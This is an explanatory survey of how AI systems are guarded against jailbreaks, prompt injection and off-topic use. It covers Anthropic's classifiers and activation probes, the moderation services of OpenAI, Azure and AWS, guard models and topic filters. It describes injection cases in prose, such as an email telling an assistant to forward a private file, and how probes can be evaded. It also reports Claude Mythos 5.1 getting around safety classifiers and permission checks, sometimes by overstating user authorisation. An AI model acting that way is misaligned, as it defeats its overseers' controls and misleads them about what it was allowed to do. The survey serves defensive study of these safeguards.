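AttentionTracker, an earlier detector, averages the weights from a few selected attention heads and applies a threshold. The researchers retrained TaskTracker's probe and DeBERTa on AlignSentinel's training data, so those two comparisons are fairer than the others. TaskTracker's error rates suggest that it is hard to tell whether added text helps with a request or conflicts with it by comparing the model's activations with and without that text.

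Prompt Guard 2 did poorly mostly because it defines an attack differently from the benchmark. In one of the benchmark's direct "injections", a user asks for a program and says it may contain infinite loops, although the developer has told the model to avoid them. Prompt Guard 2 looks for explicit attempts to override instructions, and this message contains none.

Part of the benchmark is easy. DeBERTa caught 95% of the indirect injections without seeing the user's request, so most of them must have been detectable from the wording of the tool result. The direct tests are better evidence that comparing a text with the higher-priority instruction helps. Elsewhere, the paper reports slightly worse averages for indirect injection than those in the table, with about 2% of conflicting texts missed and 1% of other texts flagged.

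AlignSentinel made more mistakes on outside benchmarks. One of these, IHEval, tests whether models respect the ranking of instructions. With Llama-3.1-8B as the protected model, the second version missed 9% of IHEval's conflicting user messages and wrongly flagged 6% of the others. It made almost no errors on IHEval's tool results. On 100 examples from another collection, it wrongly flagged 6% of the harmless texts with Llama and none with Qwen. *Prompt-Injection Probes Learn the Conversation, Not Just the Injection* (2026) raises the concern that probes may partly learn features of the conversations they train on.

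### Anthropic's written rules

Anthropic uses a probe to protect its Claude models from jailbreaks, mainly those that seek help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. It added the probe later to the system of text classifiers introduced in *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma and colleagues, January 2025).

That system starts from a "constitution", a set of plain-language rules about what the model may and may not help with. Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* gives the example of allowing college chemistry homework but not the synthesis of Schedule 1 chemicals, which are under the strictest international controls. Anthropic uses the rules to generate synthetic training examples, so when a new threat appears, it can revise the rules and generate new examples without waiting to collect real attacks.

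The first version used two classifiers trained on this data, one to check the prompt and one to check the answer as the model wrote it. Together they cut the success rate of jailbreaks from 86% to 4.4%. They increased compute by 23.7% and the refusal rate by 0.38 percentage points.

The best-known test of that system used an early prototype. According to Anthropic's February 2025 announcement, the prototype withstood thousands of hours of attacks by human testers, but it refused too many harmless requests and was expensive to run. The updated version, with the 0.38-point increase, was similarly robust in synthetic tests. Participants in a later public contest found one universal jailbreak, a single strategy that works on most of the forbidden questions in a field.

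### A cheap first stage and a costlier second

Cunningham and colleagues built a single classifier that reads prompt and answer together, but it used more compute than the two classifiers it replaced. To reduce this, they split the work into two stages. A small classifier screens every exchange and passes suspicious ones to a larger classifier, fine-tuned from Claude Haiku 4.5, which decides whether to block them. A false alarm in the first stage uses some extra compute but doesn't by itself cause a refusal, so the first stage can flag far more exchanges than the second.

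The small classifier was about a third of the size of the large one and passed about 10% of traffic on to it. Together, the two stages use about 0.33 + 0.10 = 0.43 times the compute of running the large classifier on all traffic, and the first stage accounts for more than three-quarters of that. Replacing the first stage with a probe removes nearly all of the first stage's compute.

Anthropic's probe uses the activations from every layer, joined into one long vector, and produces a logit at each token as the model writes. One odd token could otherwise stop a harmless answer, so training uses the average over the last 16 tokens:

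*z̄*ₜ = (*z*ₜ + *z*ₜ₋₁ + … + *z*ₜ₋₁₅) / 16.

In use, the system keeps a running average that gives more weight to recent tokens, because this requires storing only one number.

The training labels create another difficulty. Suppose two conversations begin with the same harmless chemistry question, and only one goes on to a forbidden recipe. Each label covers a whole conversation, so ordinary training would push the score for the shared opening towards 0.5. Cunningham and colleagues therefore multiply the error at each token by a weight,

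weightₜ = e^(*z̄*ₜ/*τ*) / Σₛ e^(*z̄*ₛ/*τ*),

where the sum covers every token position *s* with a full 16-token average, and the constant *τ* controls how strongly the highest scores dominate. The low-scoring opening then has little influence on training. A confident false alarm in a harmless conversation has a large influence, which suits a filter that can end an answer with a single flag.

They tested the probe on about 7,000 exchanges from earlier attacks by human testers, with every classifier set to flag 0.1% of ordinary chats. About 1.4% of the attacks succeeded against the probe. It did better than the small text classifier and almost as well as the one based on Haiku, but it flagged more harmless scientific requests. The probe was weaker when it used fewer layers.

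Combining the probe with the Haiku classifier worked better than using either alone or combining the two text classifiers. The text classifiers' scores agreed more closely with each other than with the probe's, so the probe was more likely to catch what a text classifier missed, and vice versa. The researchers chose the weights using the test data, which makes the result slightly optimistic, but equal weights did nearly as well.

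In the final system, the probe screens every exchange and passes about 5.5% of traffic to the text classifier. The decision then depends on both logits:

*z* = 0.55 *z*(probe) + 0.45 *z*(classifier).

The table compares the four designs. A serious vulnerability is an attack that gets answers to more than five of eight forbidden questions, each with at least half the detail an unprotected model would give.

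| Design | Relative computing cost | Serious vulnerabilities | Attempts | Real traffic refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate checks on prompt and answer | 100% | 13 | 695,000 | 0.073% |
| One classifier for the whole exchange | 150% | 2 | 226,000 | 0.038% |
| Two stages, both text classifiers | 27.8% | 5 | 569,000 | 0.036% |
| Probe, then text classifier | 3.5% | 1 | 198,000 | 0.050% |

The saving in cost is large. Anthropic puts the final system at roughly 1% of the cost of running Claude Opus 4.

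The evidence that the probe also made the system harder to break is weaker. Testers spent about 1,736 hours on the final design and found one serious vulnerability, which took 30 hours. In the same number of attempts, they would have found about two at the previous design's rate and about four at the oldest design's rate, so finding only one could easily be luck. The designs also protected different Claude models, which could explain some of the difference. No tester found a universal jailbreak for the final system that drew out answers at that level of detail to all eight questions. The same was true of the two-stage text design in its official tests, but experts outside the reward programme later found universal jailbreaks for it, using automated tools and considerable effort.

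Anthropic says refusals fell by 87%, from 0.38% to 0.05%, but the 0.38% figure comes from the 2025 paper. In the 2026 comparison, the older design refused 0.073% of traffic, so the fall was about a third. The final system in that comparison refused slightly more traffic than the two designs before it.

Anthropic also says that probes are harder to fool, because an attacker can manipulate a model's output more easily than its internal representations. *Where Do LLMs Decide to Break the Rules?* (2026) gives this claim limited support. On a difficult test set, its probe of a small open model had an AUC of 0.993, compared with 0.709 for a ready-made DeBERTa classifier. But when an attacker with full access to the model optimised attacks against the probe, the probe's detection rate at a 5% false positive rate fell from 100% to about 48%. Attackers of Claude don't have that access, which makes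 the same approach harder but leaves others possible. The paper recommends using such a probe alongside other defences.

### Safeguards on Anthropic's current models

Anthropic now sells its most capable model in two forms. Claude Fable is open to everyone and has strict safeguards for biology and cybersecurity, while Claude Mythos has looser ones and is available only to approved users. Legitimate researchers in these fields may need approval to use Mythos if they want to avoid Fable's false alarms.

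In July 2026, Anthropic added a classifier to Fable 5 after a jailbreak led the US government to impose export controls. Poireault (2026) reports in *Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back with New Security Guardrails* that the classifier blocks that technique in over 99% of cases. This figure covers only one known attack, and new attacks may get past the classifier more often.

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, published on 1 September, says that Fable's classifiers will continue to block some harmless and borderline uses. Anthropic chose a wider safety margin because the new model was better at cyberattacks. The classifiers raised fewer false alarms than Fable 5's did at launch but were still more likely to trigger than those on Claude Opus 5, a less capable model. The card's summary gives no false-positive rate, so readers cannot make a comparison with January's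 0.05%. The summary reports no evidence of a critical-severity jailbreak.

The summary also describes a problem that tests with human attackers would not reveal. While monitoring its own use of Mythos 5.1, Anthropic found cases where the model worked around safety classifiers or broken permission checks to finish a user's task, sometimes by overstating what the user had authorised. These and a few related incidents made up less than 0.01% of the outputs it monitored.

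The latest versions, Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2, keep the same division. According to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (9 November 2026), Fable's safeguards make it possible to offer the model to all users. Organisations working on cybersecurity or biomedical research can apply to use Mythos instead.

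## Moderation services and their harm categories

A moderation service is a hosted classifier that scores text or images against a list of harm categories. Developers call it over the internet, so they don't have to train or run a model. The provider chooses most of the categories, and the service can detect an attack only if one of them covers it.

### A call to OpenAI's moderation service

OpenAI's *Moderation*, a guide for developers, describes a free service that accepts text, images or both, but not audio. The application sends the material and the name of the moderation model, omni-moderation-latest. For each of 13 categories, the service returns a yes-or-no flag and a score between 0 and 1, and indicates whether the score applies to the text, the image or both. It also returns an overall flag, which is positive if any category's flag is positive.

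| Category | What it covers | Images checked? |
|---|---|---|
| Harassment | Harassing language towards any target | No |
| Harassment, threatening | Harassment that includes violence or serious harm | No |
| Hate | Hatred based on race, religion, disability and similar traits | No |
| Hate, threatening | Hate that includes violence or serious harm | No |
| Illicit | Advice or instructions for wrongdoing, such as how to shoplift | No |
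| Illicit, violent | The same, involving violence or obtaining a weapon | No |
| Self-harm | Promotion or depiction of self-harm | Yes |
| Self-harm, intent | A speaker's own acts or plans of self-harm | Yes |
| Self-harm, instructions | Encouragement or advice to commit self-harm | Yes |
| Sexual | Content meant to arouse, excluding sex education | Yes |
| Sexual, minors | Sexual content involving anyone under 18 | No |
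| Violence | Depictions of death, violence or injury | Yes |
| Violence, graphic | The same in graphic detail | Yes |

The guide shows the result for a frame from a war film. Violence scored 0.86 and was flagged, graphic violence scored 0.38 and was not, and every other category scored below 0.003. The image was therefore flagged overall, although a film archive would have no reason to remove it. OpenAI advises developers to treat the scores as signals for their own policy, not as automatic decisions to block. Even a model's refusal can be flagged if it discusses the harmful subject.

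The service does not check images for harassment, so a harassment score near 0 for a screenshot of an abusive message does not mean the message is harmless.

### No category for prompt injection

None of the 13 categories covers attempts to override a developer's instructions or take control of an application. If an employee asks the company assistant that reads invoices and email how to attack a neighbour with a weapon, the request fits the definition of violent illicit content, and the service should flag it even though the employee has used no trick.

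The second input is a supplier's email with an instruction for the assistant to forward a private file to an outside address. The instruction contains no hatred, sex, violence or self-harm, and doesn't explain how to commit a crime, so all 13 scores should be low by OpenAI's definitions. If the assistant obeys, it leaks the company's file even though the moderation service has worked as documented.

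The service can still catch a jailbreak if the harmful request inside it belongs to one of its harm categories and the wording doesn't disguise the subject.

### Scores for tools and streamed answers

Developers can call the service separately or request moderation scores along with an OpenAI model's answer. In the second case, the service scores both the input and the answer. The scores don't affect what the model writes, so the application has to check them before it shows the answer or acts on it. If moderation fails, OpenAI may return an error instead of scores. An application that treats a missing flag as "not flagged" would then let unchecked text through.

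These checks cover the arguments a model sends to a tool and the results the tool returns, as long as they appear in the conversation. They do not cover tool names, tool descriptions or the schemas that specify the format of a call. When a developer connects an outside company's tool, that company's description of the tool goes into the prompt, and this service doesn't scan it even for the 13 kinds of harm.

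When an application streams an answer, displaying it as the model writes it, the scores arrive only after the model has finished. By then, the user may have read the whole answer. The application can hold the answer back until the scores arrive, but this removes the benefit of streaming.

### How OpenAI built the classifier

OpenAI's *Omni-moderation-2024-09-26 Information for developers* (2026) only outlines how the company made its training data, which combined expert labels, synthetic text, and real traffic with identifying details removed. For details, the document refers to research on an earlier model with eight categories, which Markov, Zhang and colleagues (2022) describe in *A Holistic Approach to Undesired Content Detection in the Real World*.

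Markov and colleagues first defined sexual content, hateful content, violence, self-harm and harassment, and divided some of these categories by severity. The definitions also listed content that annotators should not flag, such as a neutral mention of a group or hate speech quoted in commentary. The researchers held regular sessions to discuss cases on which annotators and auditors disagreed, then rewrote the instructions.

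For each category, the auditors checked 10 texts that annotators had labelled undesired and 10 that the model had scored above 0.5. The first group exposed false alarms, and the second helped reveal undesired texts that annotators had missed. A random sample of labels would have revealed little, because an annotator who called everything harmless would nearly always be right.

The same rarity made it hard to find examples. Only 0.04% of sampled prompts involved self-harm and 0.017% contained hateful threats, so labelling 10,000 random prompts would turn up about four examples of self-harm and two of hateful threats. The researchers used active learning, in which the current model's scores help determine which texts people label next. They drew some texts at random, some with high scores, and some with scores near 0.5, where the model was least certain.

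In each of three test rounds, about 2,000 texts were chosen from 500,000. About 40% of the texts chosen by active learning belonged to at least one undesired category, compared with 3.4% of those chosen at random. Hateful threats appeared in 0.67% of the texts chosen by active learning and 0.03% of those chosen at random.

For categories with few or no real examples, the researchers used GPT-3 to write synthetic ones. They also used synthetic text to correct a bias in earlier versions of the model, which had classified the phrase "black women" as hateful. They wrote templates that called a subject selfish or foolish, then labelled the sentence hateful if the subject was a group of people and safe if it was an object, such as a black blanket.

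They measured the effect with AUPRC, the area under the precision-recall curve, which summarises precision across all detection rates. Perfect ranking gives 1, and random guessing gives roughly the share of texts that are harmful. Adding 69,000 of these synthetic examples to public data raised AUPRC for hate from 0.417 to 0.551, and then adding 60,000 labelled texts from real traffic raised it to 0.843. A much larger quantity of synthetic text with unchecked labels made the model worse.

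### Calibration and updates

OpenAI's *Upgrading the Moderation API with our new multimodal moderation model* (2024) introduced the current model, which is based on GPT-4o. OpenAI calibrated the model's scores to reflect the probability that a text belongs to a category. If the calibration is right, about 80% of texts that score 0.8 for violence should be violent. This may not hold for a particular application, because calibration depends on how common violence is in its traffic.

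OpenAI also said that scores would be much more consistent across future models. But it warns in its guide that developers who set their own thresholds may need to recalibrate them when OpenAI upgrades the model. OpenAI's technical reference, *Moderations*, lists the September 2024 version under its own name. Requesting that version instead of "latest" should prevent an upgrade from silently changing the scores for as long as OpenAI keeps it available.

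The developer document reports the current model's AUPRC on public data. The 2022 research links to the same test collection, which allows a rough comparison of the two models.

| Category | 2022 model | 2024 model |
|---|---|---|
| Sexual | 0.97 | 0.95 |
| Hate | 0.80 | 0.79 |
| Violence | 0.74 | 0.88 |
| Harassment | 0.62 | 0.83 |
| Self-harm | 0.81 | 0.84 |

The newer model did much better on harassment and violence but no better on hate or sexual content. The comparison is only approximate, since the newer results include categories that did not exist in 2022 and the test data may have changed. The current model's lowest figure was 0.64, for threatening harassment. The document gives no false-positive rates, so a developer can't tell from it how often the service would wrongly flag ordinary users.

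### Attack detectors beside harm categories

Microsoft and Amazon offer attack detectors alongside their harm categories. Azure's harm filter rates content as safe, low, medium or high in severity in each of four categories: hate, sexual content, violence and self-harm. Microsoft's *What is Azure AI Content Safety?* lists Prompt Shields, the attack detector, as a separate function, so a developer who uses only the harm filter gets no check for prompt attacks.

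According to Microsoft, the Prompt Shields detector for user prompts checks for attempts to change the system's rules, invented conversations inside a message, role-play that gives the model an unrestricted persona, and encoded text. The detector for documents covers the same methods and also checks for the attacker's purpose, including fraud, spreading malware, and accessing or stealing data. The instruction to forward a private file fits this last purpose, although no harm category covers it.

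Prompt Shields accepts a prompt of up to 10,000 characters and up to five documents totalling another 10,000, so a developer has to split anything longer. Microsoft trained and tested it on eight languages and warns that quality may vary in others.

AWS's *Create your guardrail* lists six categories in Bedrock Guardrails, the set of filters for AI applications from Amazon Web Services (AWS): hate, insults, sexual content, violence, misconduct and prompt attack. The last covers jailbreaks, prompt injection and, in the more advanced of two tiers, attempts to extract hidden instructions. In that tier, Bedrock can treat a plain request to repeat the system prompt as an attack.

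AWS's *Detect prompt attacks with Amazon Bedrock Guardrails* describes how developers can put tags around the user's text so that the filter checks only that text for prompt attacks. The filter can then flag a user who tells a bank's model that it is a chemistry expert, without flagging the developer's similar instruction that it is a polite banking assistant. In two of Bedrock's methods for calling a model, the filter doesn't check for prompt attacks if the tags are missing, even when the developer has switched it on.

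AWS defines all three kinds of attack as user prompts. Its description does not include instructions hidden in emails or web pages, which Microsoft's document detector is designed to find.

| Service | Harm categories | Detector for attacks by users | Detector for attacks in documents |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI moderation | 13 | None | None |
| Azure AI Content Safety | 4, with severity levels | Prompt Shields | Prompt Shields |
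| Amazon Bedrock Guardrails | 5 | Prompt attack filter | Not described |

The documentation for these attack detectors describes what they look for but gives no detection or false-positive rates. Both companies also let application owners define their own categories, such as topics a banking assistant should avoid.

### Llama Guard and Qwen3Guard

Developers who want to run moderation on their own computers can download a guard model, a language model fine-tuned to classify prompts and answers. *Llama Guard* (2023) presents Meta's first guard model. Meta found no standard list of harms, so it wrote a sample list with guidelines on what to flag in each category. It designed the model so that developers could adapt it to other guidelines.

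Llama Guard 3 is a version of Llama 3 with 8 billion parameters and 13 hazard categories. These include several that OpenAI's service lacks, such as defamation, elections, privacy, intellectual property and specialised advice. None of them covers prompt injection, which Meta handles with Prompt Guard. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* reports that filtering with Llama Guard 3 reduced Llama 3's safety violations by 65% on average across Meta's benchmarks.

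Alibaba's Qwen3Guard has eight harm categories, including copyright violation and false information on politically sensitive topics, and adds a jailbreak label for prompts (*Qwen3Guard Technical Report*, 2025). The label covers explicit attempts to override the system prompt or the model's training. Qwen3Guard could still fail to apply it to the supplier's email, because a polite request to forward a file need not mention overriding anything.

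Qwen3Guard also sorts text into safe, controversial and unsafe. To find controversial examples, the Qwen team split its training data in half. It trained a strict classifier and a lenient one on each half by changing the balance of safe and unsafe examples, then applied both to the other half. The team labelled text controversial when the two classifiers disagreed. An operator can treat controversial text as unsafe, in strict mode, or as safe, in loose mode.

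The choice between strict and loose mode matters because test collections define harm differently. The largest Qwen3Guard model, with 8 billion parameters, had an F1 score of 91.4 in strict mode and 76.0 in loose mode on the Aegis prompts. On OpenAI's moderation test data, loose mode scored higher, at 81.3 compared with 68.8 for strict mode.

With either mode used throughout, this model averages an F1 of about 86 on seven English prompt collections, slightly below the 87.0 of PolyGuard, the best competing model. The report gives a higher average of 90.0 by using whichever mode did better on each collection, but an operator has to choose a mode before knowing the labels.

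Another version, Stream Qwen3Guard, classifies an answer token by token as the model generates it, so it can stop a harmful answer partway through, which OpenAI's end-of-answer scores cannot do. The Qwen team reports that the streaming version is somewhat less accurate than the one that classifies complete text. Both versions come in three sizes and support 119 languages and dialects.

### Audits of missed harm and false flags

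Researchers outside the companies have mostly tested moderation services on hate speech. In *Lost in Moderation*, Hartmann, Oueslati and colleagues (2025) sent about five million queries to five commercial services between March and August 2024. The services included OpenAI's older moderation model, Microsoft's Azure Content Moderator (a different product from Azure AI Content Safety), and Perspective API, a widely used comment-scoring tool from Google's sister company Jigsaw.

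The table shows results on two of their four collections, each with equal numbers of hateful and harmless texts. Civil Comments consists mainly of long comments with explicit hate. The Social Bias Inference Corpus (SBIC) focuses on implied hate, such as stereotypes expressed without slurs.

| Service | Civil Comments: harmless flagged | Civil Comments: hate missed | SBIC: harmless flagged | SBIC: hate missed |
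|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon Comprehend | 7.5% | 8.1% | 12.9% | 25.1% |
| Google Natural Language | 58.4% | 1.8% | 50.3% | 22.4% |
| OpenAI | 17.1% | 25.6% | 9.0% | 53.4% |
| Azure Content Moderator | 20.4% | 28.1% | 32.0% | 42.0% |
| Perspective API | 3.3% | 20.9% | 21.8% | 55.0% |

Every service missed implied hate more often than explicit hate. Google's missed the least on both collections, but it also flagged at least half the harmless texts. Some of the errors may come from the choice of threshold. OpenAI's model classified only 67% of the SBIC texts correctly but had an AUC of 0.81, so a different threshold might have improved its accuracy.

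Hartmann and colleagues also found that the services often relied on words that name a group, such as "black". The services wrongly flagged text in which people argued against hate speech or reclaimed a slur used against them. In one test of 400 texts about Jewish people, half of them harmless, Google's service flagged 385, so it wrongly flagged at least 185 of the 200 harmless texts.

In *Model-Dependent Moderation*, Fasching and Lelkes (2025) compared seven systems, including OpenAI's current model. They combined the names of 125 groups with standard hateful phrases and calls to action to produce 958,500 sentences. Matching sentences differed only in the group named, so they could compare how a system scored the same hostility towards different groups.

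Across all seven systems, hateful sentences scored an average of 0.82 when they targeted people by sexual orientation, 0.79 by race and 0.58 by class. Sentences about "woke people" averaged 0.94 on the moderation service of Mistral, a French AI company, and 0.42 on OpenAI's. The gap was smaller for sentences about Christians, which averaged 0.97 on Mistral's service and 0.81 on OpenAI's. A platform that switched suppliers but kept the same threshold could end up enforcing very different rules.

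However, these scores measure different things. Perspective API scores toxicity, while OpenAI's scores are meant to be probabilities that a text violates one of the company's policies. OpenAI's hate category also covers only protected groups, and hostility towards other groups counts as harassment. A low hate score for text about an unprotected group may therefore partly reflect OpenAI's policy.

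Results also vary by language. Only about 5% of the training examples for OpenAI's 2022 model were in languages other than English. In OpenAI's internal test of 40 languages, the current model improved on its predecessor in 98% of them, with some of the largest gains in Telugu and Bengali.

*SITO* (2026) audits another commercial service in English, Ukrainian and Surzhyk, a mixture of Ukrainian and Russian. The service detected harm in Ukrainian and Surzhyk at least as often as in English. It wrongly flagged 4.3% of harmless texts originally written in Ukrainian and 1.3% of those in English, but the samples were too small to establish a difference. All the wrongly flagged texts originally written in Ukrainian differed only slightly from harmful ones. When the harmless English texts were translated into Ukrainian, the service flagged only 0.8% of them, so the higher rate is more likely due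 to the difficult examples than to the language.

The audit estimated that if 1% of texts were harmful, between 18% and 36% of flags would be correct for social engineering, bullying and the recruitment of people to move stolen money, the three categories with false alarms. The other three categories had no false alarms in English, but each had fewer than 120 harmless English texts, too few to rule out a false-positive rate of 3.2%. At that rate, only about one flag in five would be correct.

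*Harm Is Behavioural, Moderation Is Lexical* (2026) argues that filters miss harm and raise false flags in under-represented languages and dialects for the same reason: they judge the form of a text instead of what it does. The paper found that five systems, including two recent multilingual guard models, judged harm this way. It did not test any commercial services.

*The Enforcement and Feasibility of Hate Speech Moderation* (2026) compared Perspective API with open classifiers on hate speech on Twitter and used the best one for each language. Performance was especially poor in non-European languages, and it was worse in English than in several other European languages. In every language, fully automatic moderation would have either removed large amounts of harmless speech or missed much of the hate speech.

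The scores were more useful for deciding what people should review first. About half of the hateful tweets were in the top 3.2% of scores. But the researchers estimated that if the moderators platforms reported having for six languages reviewed the highest-scoring tweets, this would reduce users' exposure to hate by only 24.5%.

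## Topic limits and models that apply a written policy

A moderation service's fixed harm categories leave out many subjects an application's owner may want to avoid. A bank might let its assistant discuss accounts but not investments, because bad advice could cost a customer money and leave the bank liable. A question about buying gold contains nothing harmful, so a harm filter should let it through. To block the question, the bank needs a topic filter, which rejects subjects the owner has excluded or not permitted.

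The owner can limit topics by listing either forbidden or permitted subjects. A list of forbidden subjects lets everything else through, so the bank's assistant would still write a Python program or help with homework unless somebody had thought to forbid those too. A list of permitted subjects stops misuse that nobody foresaw, but it also blocks legitimate messages the owner didn't think to allow, such as a complaint about a branch's opening hours.

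### Accounts but not investments

AWS's *Block denied topics to help remove harmful content* uses a bank as an example to explain how Bedrock Guardrails blocks forbidden topics. The guardrail's owner gives each topic a name, such as "Investment Advice", and a written definition. AWS's sample definition covers questions, guidance and recommendations about managing or allocating money or assets to earn a return or reach a financial goal. The owner can also add up to five example phrases, such as "Should I invest in gold?"

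The table shows what should happen to five messages under this definition, and under a permitted list containing only the bank's accounts.

| Message | Investments forbidden | Only accounts permitted |
|---|---|---|
| "How do I close my account?" | Pass | Pass |
| "Should I move my savings into shares?" | Block | Block |
| "Write me a Python program." | Pass | Block |
| "Which of your savings accounts would earn me the most?" | Unclear | Pass |
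| An instruction, hidden in a payment reference, to reveal another account's details | Pass | Pass |

The bank would surely want to answer the question about savings accounts, but the customer is asking where to put money to earn a return, which fits AWS's definition almost exactly. AWS tells owners not to write exceptions into a definition, so the bank would have to narrow the definition rather than exempt savings accounts, perhaps limiting it to shares, bonds, funds and cryptocurrencies.

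The last message is an indirect prompt injection. It reaches the model when the customer asks for a list of recent payments, and it is only about accounts. Even a perfect topic filter of either kind would pass it, because the subject is allowed and the problem is who is giving the instruction.

### Denied topics in Bedrock

AWS allows up to 30 denied topics. According to AWS's *Safeguard tiers for guardrails policies*, a topic's definition can have up to 200 characters in the Classic tier and 1,000 in the Standard tier. Classic supports English, French and Spanish, while Standard supports many more languages and also checks text inside code, such as comments and variable names.

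Bedrock can check both the user's message and the model's answer against each topic, and the owner chooses whether a match blocks the text or only produces a report. Checking answers matters because a customer may ask an innocent question, such as how to plan for retirement, and the model may recommend a fund.

AWS also rules out negative definitions, such as "everything except medical information", so an owner cannot use this feature to allow only questions about accounts by forbidding every other topic. It advises against using topics to catch particular names or words, since Bedrock has separate filters for those.

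Published results are scarce. HKU SPACE's *Tailor responsible AI with new safeguard tiers in Amazon Bedrock Guardrails*, a copy of an AWS announcement, reports that the Standard tier raised the detection rate for denied topics by 32%. It doesn't give the starting rate, so this could mean a rise from 50% to 66% or from 70% to 92%.

### Comparing a message with the application's purpose

Singapore's Government Technology Agency, GovTech, took the permitted-list approach and used the system prompt, which most applications already have, as the description of what is allowed. *A Flexible Large Language Models Guardrail Development Methodology* (Chua, Chan and Khoo, 2024) defines a prompt as off-topic if it is irrelevant to the purpose stated in the developer's system prompt. The classifier reads the system prompt and the user's message as a pair, so a developer can use it for both a bank and a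 health service without writing a new list or training a new model.

The researchers wanted a filter that would work on an application's first day, before users had supplied any examples. They had GPT-4o write more than two million pairs of system prompts and user messages, half of them off-topic. They varied the field, length and style of the prompts, added random seed words, and included very short messages and messages in several languages.

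They used the pairs to fine-tune two small models. The first is a bi-encoder with 33 million parameters that embeds the system prompt and the message separately, then uses additional layers to compare the two and produce a score. The second, a cross-encoder built on RoBERTa, processes both texts as one sequence, so every layer can relate words in the message to words in the system prompt. The researchers compared these models with simpler methods on 17,201 pairs held out from training.

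| Method | Off-topic messages caught | Flags that were right |
|---|---|---|
| Trained cross-encoder | 99% | 99% |
| Trained bi-encoder | 95% | 99% |
| GPT-4o mini, asked to classify the message | 99% | 95% |
| GPT-4o, told to refuse off-topic requests | 97% | 94% |
| Nearest neighbours among six stored examples | 63% | 94% |
| Cosine similarity between message and system prompt | 42% | 97% |

If half the test pairs were off-topic, as in the full collection, the cross-encoder's false-positive rate was about 1% and GPT-4o mini's was about 5%. If only 2% of a bank's customer messages were off-topic, about two-thirds of the cross-encoder's flags would be correct, compared with 28% of GPT-4o mini's.

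GPT-4o wrote both the training data and the test, which gave the trained models an advantage. On 29,635 pairs written by Llama 3.1, detection rates were lower but still good, at 94% for the cross-encoder and 90% for the bi-encoder. These pairs were also synthetic, and real customers may write less tidily.

Chua and colleagues also tested the classifiers on harmful requests paired with randomly chosen system prompts. The bi-encoder flagged 99% of the requests in HarmBench, a standard collection, and the cross-encoder flagged 83%. Limiting an application to a narrow purpose can therefore block many harmful requests as a side effect. But a harmful request paired with a random system prompt is nearly always off-topic, so these results are weak evidence of how well the classifiers would catch attacks written for a particular application.

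Another collection, JailbreakBench, contains both harmful and harmless prompts. Both kinds should have been off-topic for a random application, yet the bi-encoder separated them with an AUC of 0.92. It had probably learnt to detect something besides relevance, perhaps a suspicious tone in GPT-4o's off-topic examples.

Both models take about 0.03 seconds per pair on an older graphics chip. GovTech has used the off-topic filter internally since September 2024, usually with thresholds between 0.4 and 0.6. The experiments mainly covered English and single messages, so they do not show how the models handle a follow-up such as "And the other one?", which makes sense only with the rest of the conversation. The method also requires an assistant with a reasonably narrow purpose, because no prompt is off-topic for one that may discuss anything.

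### Tests on real questions and disguised ones

Lakara, Shi and Silavong (2026), in *Fence*, built an off-topic filter for a chatbot that answers questions about a cash-management service at JPMorgan Chase. They had 250 harmless questions from real users but no off-topic ones to train on, so they used a language model to write 250.

In such a dataset, a classifier can get the right answer by learning to recognise machine-written text. To make this harder, the researchers showed a second model pairs of questions, one real and one synthetic, and asked it to identify the synthetic one and explain its choice. A third model used the explanations to improve the instructions for the first model, which wrote the synthetic questions. The researchers repeated this until the improvements became negligible.

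The test set contained 154 harmless questions and 46 off-topic ones, all from real users and labelled by people. The researchers published each filter's macro-F1 and accuracy. The last two columns show approximate numbers derived from those scores and the size of each class.

| Filter | Macro-F1 | Accuracy | Off-topic caught, of 46 | Harmless flagged, of 154 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-1B, trained | 0.66 | 76% | about 22 | about 24 |
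| Nomic embedding model, trained | 0.54 | 73% | about 9 | about 17 |
| GPT-5.2, given written instructions | 0.45 | 72% | about 2 | about 12 |
| Gemma-3-1B, untrained | 0.44 | 77% | 0 | 0 |

The untrained model had the highest accuracy because it flagged nothing. The best filter caught just under half the off-topic questions and wrongly flagged about 15% of the harmless ones. These results were far worse than GovTech's on synthetic text. When Lakara and colleagues trained the same small model on questions written in a single pass, without feedback from the second model, its macro-F1 was only 0.45.

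GPT-5.2's result probably reflects its instructions more than its ability. Another language model wrote them, and they may not have matched what the bank's staff considered off-topic. The test had only 46 off-topic questions, all from one product, so the exact rates are uncertain, but it shows how misleading a high score on synthetic questions can be.

An owner might also skip the filter and tell the model to stay within its purpose. Lei, Gumma and colleagues (2025), in *OffTopicEval*, tested this on 20 open models by giving each one 21 roles, with written lists of what it could and could not do. They asked permitted questions, plain off-topic questions, and off-topic questions that another model had disguised to look relevant.

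| Model | Permitted questions answered | Plain off-topic refused | Disguised off-topic refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.3 (70B) | 99.6% | 70% | 4% |
| Qwen-3 (235B) | 99% | 99% | 29% |
| Gemma-3 (27B) | 74% | 94% | 18% |
| Mistral (24B) | 73% | 99.9% | 76% |

The first three models failed to refuse an average of 12% of the plain off-topic questions and 83% of the disguised ones. (The 71% that the paper's introduction gives for the disguised questions is the average drop in these models' refusal rates.) Mistral's model resisted the disguises much better, but it also refused more than a quarter of the permitted questions. These tests used models acting as assistants, so a separate topic filter might do better or worse on the same questions.

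### Judges that take a rule in plain language

An LLM judge is a general language model that a developer asks to decide whether a text breaks a rule. OpenAI's *Off Topic Prompts* describes a judge that enforces a list of permitted topics. The developer chooses a model, sets a threshold and describes the application's purpose. The example uses GPT-5 with a threshold of 0.7 for an online shop's customer support, which includes orders, returns, shipping and product questions. OpenAI's *Custom Prompt Check* accepts other rules, such as when to pass a customer to a senior member of staff.

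The confidence score that such a judge returns may measure how sure it is of its verdict, whether or not it flags the text. In OpenAI's sample result for the off-topic check, the score is 0.85, above the threshold, but the judge has not flagged the text. A developer should check what the score means before adjusting the threshold. OpenAI also warns that accurate detection depends on how well the developer writes the description.

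Some companies now train models to apply rules they have not seen before. OpenAI released gpt-oss-safeguard in two sizes in October 2025. The developer gives it a written policy and a text, and it writes out its reasoning before giving a label. Mistral released Shieldstral on 4 August 2026. The developer writes the policy as a yes-or-no question at the time of use, according to Mistral AI's *Introducing Shieldstral*. The bank could ask, "Does this message request investment advice?", and change the question the next day without retraining the model.

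| | Shieldstral | gpt-oss-safeguard-20b | gpt-oss-safeguard-120b |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parameters | 3 billion | 21 billion, of which 3.6 billion are active | 117 billion |
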